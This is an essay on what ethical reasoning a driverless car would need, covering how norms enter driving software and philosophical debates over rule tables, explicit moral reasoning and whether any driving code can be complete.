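# Knowing what one ought to do at the wheel: the ethical reasoning a driverless car would need

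## What it means for a car to know what it ought to do

A driverless car is a road vehicle that software drives for the whole trip, so nobody aboard has to watch the road or be ready to take over. They already carry passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and elsewhere. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had about 3,000 of them in February 2026. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its cars drive more than four million miles a week.

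Driving requires two kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge of facts, such as that a cyclist is ahead, doing 10 mph, which sensors can establish. The other is *ought knowledge*, or knowledge of what one should do, such as that a car should leave the cyclist room. This is knowledge of norms, which are standards of what one must, may or must not do, whether they come from law, custom or morality. How a car could have ought knowledge, and how much of it driving requires, depends partly on philosophy and partly on how engineers build the cars.

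### Facts, norms and the gap between them

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, complained that moral writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading was that no evaluative conclusion follows logically from purely factual premises. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* shortens this to "No-Ought-From-Is". Other interpreters think Hume made the milder claim that people could never have discovered right and wrong by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval.

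(The strict version needs some repair. Arthur Prior, a logician, showed in 1960 that its simplest form fails. From "a cyclist is ahead" it follows, trivially, that "a cyclist is ahead or the car ought to stop". If that mixed sentence counts as an "ought", the gap is already crossed. If it counts as a mere "is", then adding the fact that no cyclist is ahead yields a plain "ought" from facts alone. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, offers a reformulation meant to survive such tricks.)

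A car can't work out what it ought to do from laser echoes alone, so a legislator, an engineer, or the drivers whose habits became training data have to supply that. In *The folly of trolleys*, a Brookings Institution paper, Heather Roff (2018) argues against the hope that a learning system will find the right conduct by itself. She says engineers have to specify what "right" is before the system can learn it, and "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help."

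"The law forbids crossing this line" is a fact about the law, and a car can store it like any other fact. It is a further claim that the car ought, all things considered, to obey the law here.

### Where norms enter a driving system

The engineers' vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016_202104* (2021), a standard that grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Driverless cars belong to Levels 4 and 5, where the system performs the whole "dynamic driving task" and can bring the car to safety unaided. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Deciding what the rules permit is not listed separately and falls mostly under manoeuvre planning.

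A Level 4 car works only within its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers built it for. One example in the standard is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Choosing the domain is one way to handle norms, because the designers of that vehicle can ignore motorway rules. When the car leaves its domain, or something breaks, the system tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

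Inside the domain, the system perceives, predicts and plans. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such design. A fast component combines camera, laser and radar data into a picture of the objects around the car. A slower component, a model trained on images and language together, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the model can signal that the car should turn around or go another way, even if the lane is physically clear. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate possible trajectories. The planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the path and speed.

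Norms can enter this system at several points, most visibly as hard limits. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company runs a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and stops those that fail. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a paper on off-road vehicles, explains that a hard constraint counts all violations the same, while a soft constraint grades them by size, so a vehicle that has to break it does so by as little as possible. A hard limit is therefore too crude to distinguish a tyre's width over the centre line from a full pass in the wrong lane.

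Soft constraints are part of the cost function, a formula that scores possible paths so that the planner can pick the one with the lowest score. Each norm becomes a weighted term in the formula. *Mosaic* (2026), a research planner, first discards unsafe paths and then scores the rest. Time-to-collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course, gets the heaviest weight. Progress along the route also counts, and comfort serves as a tiebreaker. The mark for driving direction drops from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0 as the longest stretch driven against traffic grows. Another factor penalises any path that covers less than a fifth of the distance expected at the current speed, so standing still is penalised too. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) measures the car's progress against the point that an expert driver reached in the recorded data, where a valid record exists, so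 the expert's pace determines what counts as too slow.

Training data introduces norms less openly. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving, which include drivers' bad habits, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. Its system also learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. An automated evaluator called the Critic flags poor driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, and improved versions of that driving become training examples. The Critic's standards reflect somebody's view of how drivers ought to behave.

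Waymo treats its detailed maps as a "prior", a stored expectation that the car combines with what its sensors detect. This leaves computing power free for handling a detour or a temporary stop sign. When a map records a speed limit or a no-crossing line, the car receives a rule made by lawmakers in the same format as a physical fact, such as the position of a kerb.

Finally, a driverless car can get help from a person over a data link. SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice from a human elsewhere when the system meets a situation it cannot manage; the human does not drive. Waymo had about 70 such agents on duty at a time in February 2026, and its system can reject their suggestions. Agents often supply facts, such as which lane a strange arrangement of traffic cones is meant to close. But in one case in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an agent supplied an exception to a rule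 in the software. Waymo's cars do not ordinarily enter private driveways, but on a blocked, narrow street the agent's guidance had the car use one to make room for a truck.

Some companies are moving towards a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems brings risks. Waymo is not neutral, since it competes with these companies. Still, a pure version of that design has no separate limit or formula to inspect, and any norms it has came from training.

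### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A car could have norms in all these places and still not reason about any of them. The usual terms for that difference come from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, divided ethical agents into four kinds, and his later magazine essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* explains them plainly.

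An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A navigation app that routes commuters past a primary school is an example.

An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. Moor's examples are cockpit warning devices and cash machines that dispense the right amount. Automatic emergency braking is a good example in cars. It brakes when a collision is imminent, but nothing in its software represents the wrongness of hitting people.

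An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information, work out what to do in various situations, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Such a car would represent principles such as the ban on crossing a solid line and the duty to give cyclists room, along with their priorities and exceptions, and use them to choose its path. In Moor's phrase, it would act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. A programmer could write these principles in, or a neural network could learn them.

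A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, which people usually attribute to one another. An ordinary adult driver is an example.

A machine can be more than one of Moor's kinds of agent, and real driving systems do not fit neatly into the categories. Waymo's validation layer represents traffic laws in a form it can check a trajectory against, which is more than a reflex. Resolving a conflict between two of those laws, which Moor requires of an explicit agent, would be a further ability.

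### Three senses of "knowing what one ought to do"

Someone who remarks that a car "knows" to keep back from cyclists may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

The weakest is *conforming*, which means the car behaves as the norm requires. An observer can check this from outside with a camera and a stopwatch. An implicit ethical agent can conform as well as any other agent.

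*Representing* is a claim about the inside of the system. Something in it stands for the norm as a norm, and the system consults it. A penalty of 50 points for crossing a solid line barely qualifies, if it qualifies at all. From the number alone nobody could tell a prohibition from a mild preference, or find out what the line is for and when an exception lifts the ban. The penalty is better described as a behavioural rule, an instruction that ties a situation to a manoeuvre or a limit with no reason attached. (The border is blurry. A traffic law coded as a pass-or-fail test sits close to it.)

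*Deriving* means working out what a norm requires in a case nobody wrote down in advance, including which norm gives way when two conflict. This is explicit normative reasoning. Testing for it requires new cases, because a well-drilled car would behave just as well in familiar traffic without it. Moor suggests asking the machine to justify its decisions, because people disagree too much about the right answers to judge its competence by comparing its verdicts with theirs.

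A car can conform to a norm without representing it, as when slow traffic keeps it within a speed limit it has no record of. It can also represent the limit in its map and still exceed it, if its cost function penalizes lateness heavily enough. Deriving what it ought to do requires representing norms, since the car needs them to reason from, but does not guarantee conforming, because the car could reason its way to a wrong answer.

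### The cyclist and the double yellow line

A small traffic problem shows how much these can differ. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put it to experts in an interview study, reported in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. A passenger is riding to the office in an automated car for an important meeting. At its present speed, the car will arrive on time, in 20 minutes. The road is divided by solid double yellow lines, which traffic in either direction may not cross for safety reasons. The car comes up behind a cyclist moving at half its speed. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for now. Suppose also that the car is fully driverless, so the passenger cannot take the wheel.

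Each minute behind the bicycle delays the passenger by half a minute, and following it the whole way would turn a 20-minute trip into 40 minutes, but nobody's life is at stake. *CARE Drive* (2026), a later framework that reuses the case, treats it as a trade-off among legality, efficiency and comfort. It includes the cyclist's comfort because having a car linger behind is unpleasant for the cyclist.

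If the car only has to conform to a norm, two behavioural rules are nearly enough: never cross a solid double line, and keep a set distance from the cyclist. An ordinary cost function could allow the resulting behaviour. Under *Mosaic*'s formula, a car that slows to the cyclist's pace still covers at least half the distance expected of it, so it avoids the penalty for standing still, which starts below a fifth. But whether overtaking conforms to the law can depend on the country and the car's speed. One of the experts, a British consultant, pointed out that a driver in the UK may legally cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Since the cyclist is moving at half the car's speed, that exception applies only if the car approached at less than 20 mph.

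A car that represents the norms would store the prohibition explicitly as a prohibition, along with its legal source and any such exception. It would also store the duty to give the cyclist room and perhaps a duty not to hold up the traffic behind. (The passenger's meeting would count only as an interest, since no norm entitles anyone to arrive on time.) An engineer could then see which norm kept the car behind the bicycle. But without priorities among the norms, the car might have all the relevant ones stored and still be unable to derive a decision from them.

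A car that derives what it ought to do has to reason from the purpose of the lines that forbid passing, which is safety, and work out whether that purpose still applies while the far lane is empty. The answer depends partly on geometry. A car passing at twice the cyclist's speed covers two metres of road for every metre it gains, so gaining 30 metres takes 60 metres of road, and in that time an oncoming car at the same speed would cover another 60. The lane therefore has to be visibly empty for at least 120 metres, and the lack of a safe passing zone suggests that it may not be. Suppose the view is clear for half a kilometre. The law still forbids the pass, though it would probably hurt nobody and the cyclist might welcome it. What the car should do then depends on how much a legal prohibition matters when its purpose seems absent, which the car can't determine from its sensors.

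One question is whether a driverless car needs to derive what it ought to do, or whether enough well-chosen behavioural rules would make it behave acceptably without explicit normative reasoning. Another is whether anyone can write a complete ethical code for driving, with norms, priorities and exceptions that give an acceptable answer for every situation a car can meet in its operational design domain.

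## Arguments over whether right conduct needs normative reasoning

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that a car can drive acceptably only if someone has reasoned about norms on its behalf. Even when a car runs entirely on behavioural rules, its designers chose those rules for reasons. They disagree about whether the car must also do some of the reasoning itself, and several of the best-known arguments prove less about the car than they seem to.

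### Breaking a rule to serve its purpose

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, give the most direct argument for putting the reasoning in the car. They adapt Moor's terms. A machine fulfils an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it, whereas an explicit agent can sometimes break a rule to serve the aim behind it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

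1. A car will sometimes be able to reduce the risk of a serious accident greatly by breaking a traffic rule.
2. If people consider such cars safe, they are entitled to expect the car to break the rule in those cases.
3. A car that cannot violate its rules cannot meet that expectation.
4. So the car needs some form of explicit ethical agency.

A car can break a traffic rule when it should without any normative reasoning, because a designer can write the exception into the car's own rules: cross the solid line if a person is in the lane, braking won't stop the car in time and the opposite lane is empty. The argument that a car must reason normatively because it must sometimes break its rules therefore depends on a further premise, that designers cannot write down all the exceptions. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues believe something like this. They hold that the most important norms are too vague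 and too sensitive to context to be much use except to someone who can reason about applying them. Whether that is true of driving depends on whether an ethical code for driving can be complete.

Their formal definition shows what they think an explicit agent has that other machines lack. It classifies the actions open to a machine at a given moment by whether the machine treats them as permitted, whether they really are permitted (by the expectations people have of it), and whether they would count as malfunctions. An implicit agent treats as permitted only actions that really are permitted, and anything else it did would be a malfunction. An explicit agent has at least one option that is wrong without being a malfunction. No machine can be both at once, because an implicit agent would have to treat that option as permitted, and then it would not be wrong.

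Dyrkolbotn and colleagues count a machine as an explicit agent only if nobody can guarantee its good behaviour. Oddly, a car that derived every decision from norms would therefore count as implicit if its makers could prove that it never went wrong. But explicit normative reasoning concerns how the car reaches its decisions, not whether anyone can guarantee its behaviour. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also refuse to call a machine explicit if it merely picks the best-scoring outcome from a set of numbers, which would exclude a car that uses an ordinary cost function.

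### What drivers do and what they ought to do

A company might try to avoid normative reasoning by having the car copy good drivers or follow the majority in a survey. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use Singer's version of the is-ought gap to argue that this cannot justify a norm. Even if most drivers tailgate, or think tailgating is fine, it does not follow that a car may tailgate. As a warning, they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users and was soon answering racist and misogynistic messages with similar ones.

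Adding the premise that machines ought to have human values, whatever those are, would make the inference valid, but that premise is itself a norm and needs its own defence. Surveying moral philosophers instead of drivers doesn't help much either. Kim and colleagues cite research that found professional ethicists' judgements as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's, and identifying the unbiased judgements would require a standard.

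Behaviour and opinion still matter, because norms depend on facts about them. Kim and colleagues start from an *action plan*, an action together with the agent's reasons for it. An ethical principle then yields a "test proposition", which must be true for the plan to be ethical, and observation helps to settle whether it is. One of their principles, generalization, requires that the agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act on them while the reasons still held. Suppose the plan is to use an ambulance's siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. If most drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance used them on every trip, the plan fails this test.

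Another principle requires the action with the greatest expected net benefit, among those that pass the other tests. Which action that is can depend on what local drivers expect. In some parts of the world, drivers pull out of a side street into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere the same move is dangerous because nobody expects it.

Their hardest driving case involves a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. They apply the principle of respect for autonomy, which rules out plans that the agent must believe are incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people consent. The principle permits braking, since the driver behind might avoid a collision, but rules out failing to brake, since the car would certainly hit the pedestrian. Braking is probably the right answer, but the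 test depends only on whether the following driver *could* avoid a collision, so the result is the same whether the chance of a rear-end crash is 5% or 95%. A designer would surely want the car to take that chance into account.

In these examples, Kim and colleagues say that when the vehicle is autonomous, the agent is the designer of its software. The designer has the reasons and can run the tests. They do think the part of the system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of if-then rules, but the test propositions need not be in the car. Their argument rules out data as the only source of norms, but it is compatible with giving the car a table of well-justified behavioural rules.

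### A car that has to justify itself

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, point out that morality is partly a social practice. People ask each other for reasons, dispute them, and demand apologies when the reasons are bad. A machine that takes over human decisions joins that practice, so it should be able to give reasons too. To do so, it has to represent moral reasoning in a form people can understand. Its explanation must also reflect, at least to some degree, the process that produced the decision, or it will be only a "just-so" story.

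They think this matters most where nobody can judge a machine by its results. If a system recommends patients for one cancer treatment, doctors can evaluate it by counting deaths and illness. A system that manages all of a hospital's treatment decisions has to rank groups of patients, and no count can show whether it ranked them well. Driving includes both sorts of decision. Safety researchers can count collisions, but they have no comparable measure of how long a car should hold up a bus to stay behind a bicycle.

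Dyrkolbotn and colleagues doubt that reasons are good evidence of how a machine works. Different ethical theories can recommend the same action for different reasons, so a machine with a clever enough "rationalisation engine" could attach a respectable reason to almost anything it did. This objection is strong against explanations a car produces after acting, but weaker against a log of the norms it consulted beforehand. Cave and colleagues also worry that people could exploit persuasive machines to win acceptance for bad behaviour.

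A simpler reply is that someone other than the car can also explain its behaviour. If a rule kept the car behind the bicycle, the company can say why it wrote the rule. It can also apologise and make reparation. Cave and colleagues note that corporations sometimes seem to apologise, though they presumably feel no remorse, and that they own property they can offer as reparation. But the company's reasons cover only the situations its designers considered. In other situations, it can explain how the rule produced the behaviour but can offer no reason for the behaviour itself.

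### Law, owners and luck

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, deny that cars have moral agency or need it. To them, a car that has learned to speed is a malfunctioning tool, and the remedy is to reprogram it. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Society has already settled many important choices, such as stopping at stop signs, by making laws. The car only has to comply.
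2. Society has judged the choices that the law leaves open not to be significantly harmful, so owners and users can make them.
3. The situations that neither law nor personal choice covers are extremely rare.
4. So there is little need to teach machines ethics, even if someone could.

They propose an "ethics bot" for the choices left to owners. This program infers someone's moral preferences from records of what that person does. If the owner buys recycled paper and gives to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, the bot might have the car switch off its engine at stops. They would handle the rare situations by letting chance decide who gets hurt and having no-fault insurance pay. Like Kim and colleagues, they distrust copying drivers, because it would teach a car not "what is ethical, but what is common". The ethics bot also copies people, but only within the limits of the law.

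The premise about law works well for stop signs but less well when laws are vague or conflict, because the car then needs some way to determine what counts as compliance.

The premise about owners is weaker. Etzioni and Etzioni use the example of the duty to yield to pedestrians, and suggest that a considerate owner's car would give pedestrians a wide margin, while another owner's car would leave little more than the legal minimum. This difference affects pedestrians, who have no say in who owns the car. In a driverless taxi, the preferences would have to come from the company or from a passenger making a short trip.

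Etzioni and Etzioni describe the leftover cases as "once-in-a million-miles situations". By the end of 2016 Waymo's cars had driven a little over two million miles, so they would have met about two such situations. At more than four million miles a week, its fleet would meet about four every week and over 200 a year. Choices about whom to injure are probably much rarer, since the American figures they cite for 2013 are 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. The cyclist on the road with the double yellow line is a more ordinary problem. Where the law has no exception for slow cyclists, Etzioni and Etzioni's car stays behind the bicycle without having been taught any ethics.

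### Moral situations and moral roles

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, put the burden of proof on the people who want to build machines that reason morally. Three of the arguments they criticise bear on cars.

One argument for building machines that reason about ethics is that they are inevitable, because robots will enter situations with moral stakes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that being in a moral situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its findings to a human operator, who makes the decision.

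Another argument is that moral reasoning would stop machines from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people have always handled dangerous machines with safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers, and limits on use, such as keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. They add that if "moral" only means "safe", engineers should call the machine safe.

The last argument is that complex machines need moral competence because their behavior is unpredictable. The reply is to restrict the context in which they operate. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may not know its next move, but this endangers no one because the program only plays Go.

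These replies apply less well to a driverless car. An operational design domain restricts the roads, speeds and weather in which the car drives, but not what other people do on those roads. The comparison with Corti fails more clearly, because Corti's operator is in charge, whereas nobody aboard a driverless car is, and Waymo's remote agents only advise. Someone or something else must now judge when to give way, which used to be part of the driver's role. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that the designers now make that judgment, which is a fair answer, but only for the situations the designers foresaw.

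(Part of the quarrel is about a word. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve "artificial moral agent" for machines that reason morally without live human input. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), discussing their paper on behalf of machine ethics, also count implicitly ethical machines. On that definition automatic emergency braking comes close to qualifying.)

Cave and colleagues offer a more careful version of the argument from complexity. Detecting whether a person has walked onto the production floor may be a very hard factual problem for an automated factory, but the ethical problem is trivial, because the factory should shut down whenever it detects someone. Cave and colleagues argue that a machine needs ethical reasoning only under what they call moral complexity, where human ethicists can't state a general and fully specific principle for what to do, and the situations vary so much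 that nobody can list them in advance.

Uncertainty can create moral complexity, just as conflicting duties can. Suppose a car's sensors detect something that is probably a plastic bag but might be a child. An emergency stop risks a crash from behind, but carrying on risks hitting a child, which would be much worse. A designer can write a behavioural rule that makes the car brake whenever the probability of a child exceeds a fixed threshold. That rule is inadequate if the right threshold depends on circumstances the designer did not list.

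### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defend the common moral aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. The first is that moral judgement does not reduce to rules a computer could follow. The second, which would stand even if the machine never made a mistake, is that decisions about life and death should be made for the right reasons. A machine cannot do this, they argue, because treating something as a reason takes attitudes, such as beliefs, that machines do not have. Such a machine is comparable to a soldier who shoots only legitimate targets but is never moved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy.

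They do not claim that this objection is always decisive. If a machine made far fewer mistakes than people do, that could outweigh the objection, and a driverless car might well be such a machine.

If the objection is sound, it counts equally against a car that looks up rules and a car that reasons from norms, since neither has the attitudes in question. The same is true of an objection based on empathy, which people often expect robots to lack, as Jenkins and Purves (2016) note in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*. A car's movements also may not be actions in the sense the objection requires. Asking what a car should do may be like asking what an avalanche should do, and Purves and colleagues themselves allow that a more precise question might be what the programmers, who can act for reasons, should have designed the car to do.

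### Public right before private ethics

For some duties, motives may not matter. Wright's *Rightful Machines* (2022) uses Immanuel Kant's distinction between *duties of right*, which others may rightfully enforce, and *duties of virtue*, which they may not, because people dispute what such duties require in particular cases. Someone who keeps a contract only for fear of being sued still fulfils a duty of right, so a machine without free will or good intentions can fulfil one too.

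Wright argues that because people are equals, no one may impose a private view of everyone's rights on the rest, and only public institutions can settle disputes about those rights in everyone's name. Their decisions therefore take priority over anyone's individual ethical judgement, including that of a machine's builders, and Wright concludes that a moral machine must first be "rightful".

On this view, the car may not cross the double yellow line in the cyclist case, even with a clear view for half a kilometre. The road authority has prohibited crossing, and the car has no standing to decide that the line's purpose is absent today. But if a child runs into the road, the duty to stay behind the line conflicts with another duty of right, because Wright holds that drivers have a legal duty to drive safely, which here means swerving to miss the child. Where public law has not ranked the two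 duties, Wright falls back on minimising violations of people's rights. Wright's car and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' car would probably both swerve.

The position is less helpful when public authorities impose conflicting duties. Wright borrows an example in which one traffic law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and an agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright holds that neither duty is rightfully enforceable until a legislature or court resolves the conflict, which justice requires them to do. That may take months, but the car will reach the sign in seconds, so it needs a default. Whoever writes that default exercises the private judgement that Wright wants to exclude.

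Wright addresses people who build explicitly moral machines, but notes that engineers could make machines conform to duties of right with symbolic rules, machine learning or a mixture. On this view, most of the reasoning belongs to legislatures and courts.

### Two cars that pass the same tests

Imagine two cars that behave identically in 10,000 test situations. One, the table car, looks up each situation in a long list of behavioural rules. The other, the reasoning car, stores norms with their purposes, priorities and exceptions, and works out from them what to do. Both stay behind a cyclist, and both cross the line to avoid a child when the far lane is empty. The table car does so because its designers foresaw that case. Nobody could tell from the test results which car was which. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues point out that any finite number of observations is consistent with any number of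 ethical theories. They call it "ethical imitation" when a machine appears to follow a theory it does not implement, and think this is likely to be the usual case in the early years of machine ethics.

A car that looks up its actions in a table and a car that reasons about what to do may act alike in 10,000 test situations but differently in the next. Twenty yes-or-no features of a road scene (such as whether the line is solid, someone is on the crossing, or an officer is directing traffic) make about a million combinations, so the tests cover at most one per cent of them. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane and a local resident is waving cars across the double line. The table has no row for this, so the first car falls back on the nearest row or on a default, such as stopping. The reasoning car can work out that the line is there to prevent head-on crashes, that the resident can see past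 the tree, and that crossing slowly would be consistent with the line's purpose.

It could also be wrong, since the resident has no authority and may be waving at a neighbour. Cave and colleagues stress that even the best reasoner goes wrong when it starts from false premises, and that small systematic mistakes add up to serious ones when a large manufacturer repeats them around the world. The table car's mistake in this case causes a traffic jam, but at another gap in the table, following the nearest row could kill someone.

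The cars also differ in how engineers correct them. If the law changed to let drivers cross a solid line to pass slow cyclists, engineers could add one exception to the reasoning car's norms, whereas they would have to revise every row of the table that involves a cyclist and a line. (A badly written exception would spread just as easily.)

If the table were complete and correct, the two cars would always behave the same way, but they would differ in what they could explain. The reasoning car can report which norm kept it behind the bicycle. Engineers can check the report by deleting that norm and running the scene again. If the car still stays behind, either the report was false or another norm was enough by itself. The table car can report only which row it used. The designers may have recorded the reason for that row in their documents.

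Responsibility is more contentious. When an implicit agent violates an expectation, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues treat this as evidence of a defect, and ordinary product liability applies, as it does to a toaster that electrocutes someone. When an explicit agent violates an expectation, this is not evidence of a defect, and they think the law would have to move towards a standard of due care for the machine's own behaviour. On their criteria, the two cars differ because the maker can check one car's table row by row but cannot guarantee what the reasoning car will conclude in an open environment.

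This does not obviously move responsibility away from people. The company chose to sell a car whose conclusions it could not guarantee, and Etzioni and Etzioni would hold owners, programmers and manufacturers liable for either car. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept that strict liability, under which someone pays regardless of fault, might work legally. They object that it would discourage people from developing explicit agents and shield the technology from close scrutiny. Those are arguments about policy, and a court could accept them without blaming the car.

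### Reasoning before, during and after the drive

The comparison treats reasoning as something that happens inside a car while it drives. Kuipers (2016), in *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots*, describes moral judgement as several processes that run at different speeds. The quickest matches the situation to a stored pattern and triggers a response. A slower process of reflection mostly builds a justification for that response. In the slowest, people influence one another's judgements through examples and arguments, over years or even centuries. The results of slow deliberation get "compiled" into quick rules, so a driver who brakes for a child without thinking is still relying on a great deal of earlier deliberation.

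Applied to a driverless car, this separates the work of designers beforehand, of the car in the moment and of reviewers afterwards.

Kuipers thinks people are asking the wrong question when they ask whether a car that can't stop in time should hit a pedestrian or endanger its passengers, because by then there is no right answer. In a narrow street with blocked views, the car should already have been driving slowly, leaving plenty of room at blind entries and responding visibly to signs that pedestrians may be near. Designers can write rules for all of this behaviour in advance.

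The argument for using stored rules while driving is that deliberation takes too long. This is a good reason when a child runs into the road, because a car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres every second. It is a poor reason on the road with the double yellow line, where the car may follow the bicycle for many minutes. In that time, a car with the right norms could reason about them, or a remote agent could do the reasoning instead.

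Reviewers include engineers, crash investigators and courts. Kuipers draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people's own reasoning rarely changes their moral judgements, while other people's examples and justifications often do. A car's inability to examine its own conduct therefore counts less against it, provided that others examine that conduct and revise the rules. But Kuipers also wants robots to be able to explain their judgements and to understand other people's explanations, since this is how a society's norms develop.

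If reviewers found that a fleet was spending thousands of hours a year behind bicycles on empty roads, they could ask legislators for an exception like the British one, and the next software update could then add it to every car. But they would find a more dangerous gap in the rules only after a car had hit someone.

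## Arguments over whether any ethical code can be complete

Reviewers may find some gaps in a car's rules only after it has hit someone, so it would be better if its designers could write rules with no gaps. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can write such rules for ethics or law as a whole, and more recent papers add arguments from the theory of computation. Whether these arguments apply to an ethical code for driving depends on what "complete" means and on how much simpler driving is than the rest of life.

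### Some answer, one answer, the right answer

A code is *gapless* if it gives some answer in every situation the car can meet. It is *consistent* if it also never gives two answers that the car can't both follow. It is *correct* if, on top of this, the answer is always acceptable, so that its coverage is 100%. ("Acceptable" allows for there being several good ways to pass a parked van.)

An ethical code can easily cover every situation, even if its only rule is "never move". More usefully, designers can write a thousand rules and add "if none of these applies, stop". This code also covers every situation, but stopping is the wrong action when the car is on a level crossing.

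Making a code consistent is slightly harder than making it gapless. Designers can rank all the norms strictly and let the higher one win, which would settle Wright's example of the stop sign in front of a military base. A ranking doesn't help when a norm conflicts with itself, as when a car can avoid either of two pedestrians but not both, so the code also needs a tiebreaker, such as "steer left". A code with a default, a ranking and a tiebreaker can be gapless and consistent but still terrible, so the serious arguments are about whether a code is correct.

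### Driving with due care

A catch-all duty such as "drive with due care" looks like a shortcut to all three. It applies everywhere, and it seems correct too, since whatever a careful driver would do is what the car ought to do. (Traffic laws contain duties like this.)

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why lawmakers use broad standards such as due care in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. Situations that call for care vary too much for anyone to list the right precautions in advance. The standard therefore aims to prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much of people's other legitimate interests. Drivers lose almost nothing by stopping, looking and listening, unless they are taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. Hart thinks nobody can decide how to balance the two aims before seeing the cases. The law leaves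 that judgment to individuals, and courts tell them afterwards if they got it wrong.

Suppose a car enters a street 500 metres long with parked cars on both sides, and a child could run out from between any two of them. At 30 mph the car takes 37 seconds to drive the length of the street, and needs about 13 metres to stop once hard braking begins. At 20 mph it takes 56 seconds and needs about 6 metres. At 10 mph it takes nearly two minutes and needs less than 2 metres. Every reduction in speed makes the street safer and the trip longer. "Due care" rules out 60 mph and probably doesn't require walking pace, but it doesn't specify the exact speed the car needs.

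Either designers supply that number beforehand, which means again writing behavioural rules for streets they haven't seen, or the car works it out on the spot, which requires explicit normative reasoning. The catch-all duty therefore makes the code formally complete by assuming a driver who can already judge what care requires.

### What a good driver notices

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no set of rules could capture what a good person knows. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell counts this sensitivity as knowledge. He denies that this knowledge consists of general principles, such as "one should comfort friends in trouble", that combine with the facts of a case to yield a decision. Someone would have to be able to write such principles down, and McDowell thinks that however subtle the rules were, cases would "inevitably turn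 up" in which applying them mechanically would strike even their author as wrong. The author need not have changed her mind, because her view never fitted into a formula.

McDowell gives little direct evidence for this. He says it should be plain "to an unprejudiced eye" and cites Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. Most of his argument is against one reason for resisting the claim, the idea that anyone who judges consistently must be following a principle. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 gets as far as 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and sincerely believes this is going on in the same way. Nothing the pupil wrote before 1000 ruled this out. McDowell concludes that people apply rules in the same way, even in arithmetic, because they share a sense of what counts as similar, not because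 grasping the rule sets some mechanism running in each head. If so, the lack of a moral formula wouldn't make moral judgement arbitrary. But this shows only that good judgement could do without a formula, which leaves open whether one exists.

A driving case makes the claim more plausible. A car is waiting to turn out of a side street while a slow line of vehicles passes, with gaps long enough to merge into safely. Most drivers would see that it was a funeral and wait. An engineer can add a rule about funerals. Another day, the line is just two cars, and the second is following the first to a hospital because its driver doesn't know the way. The engineer can add a rule for that too, once someone has noticed that it matters. For McDowell, the skill is noticing which fact is important, such as the hearse rather than the length of the gap. He denies that anyone could rank such concerns "in advance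 of all the predicaments with which life may confront one".

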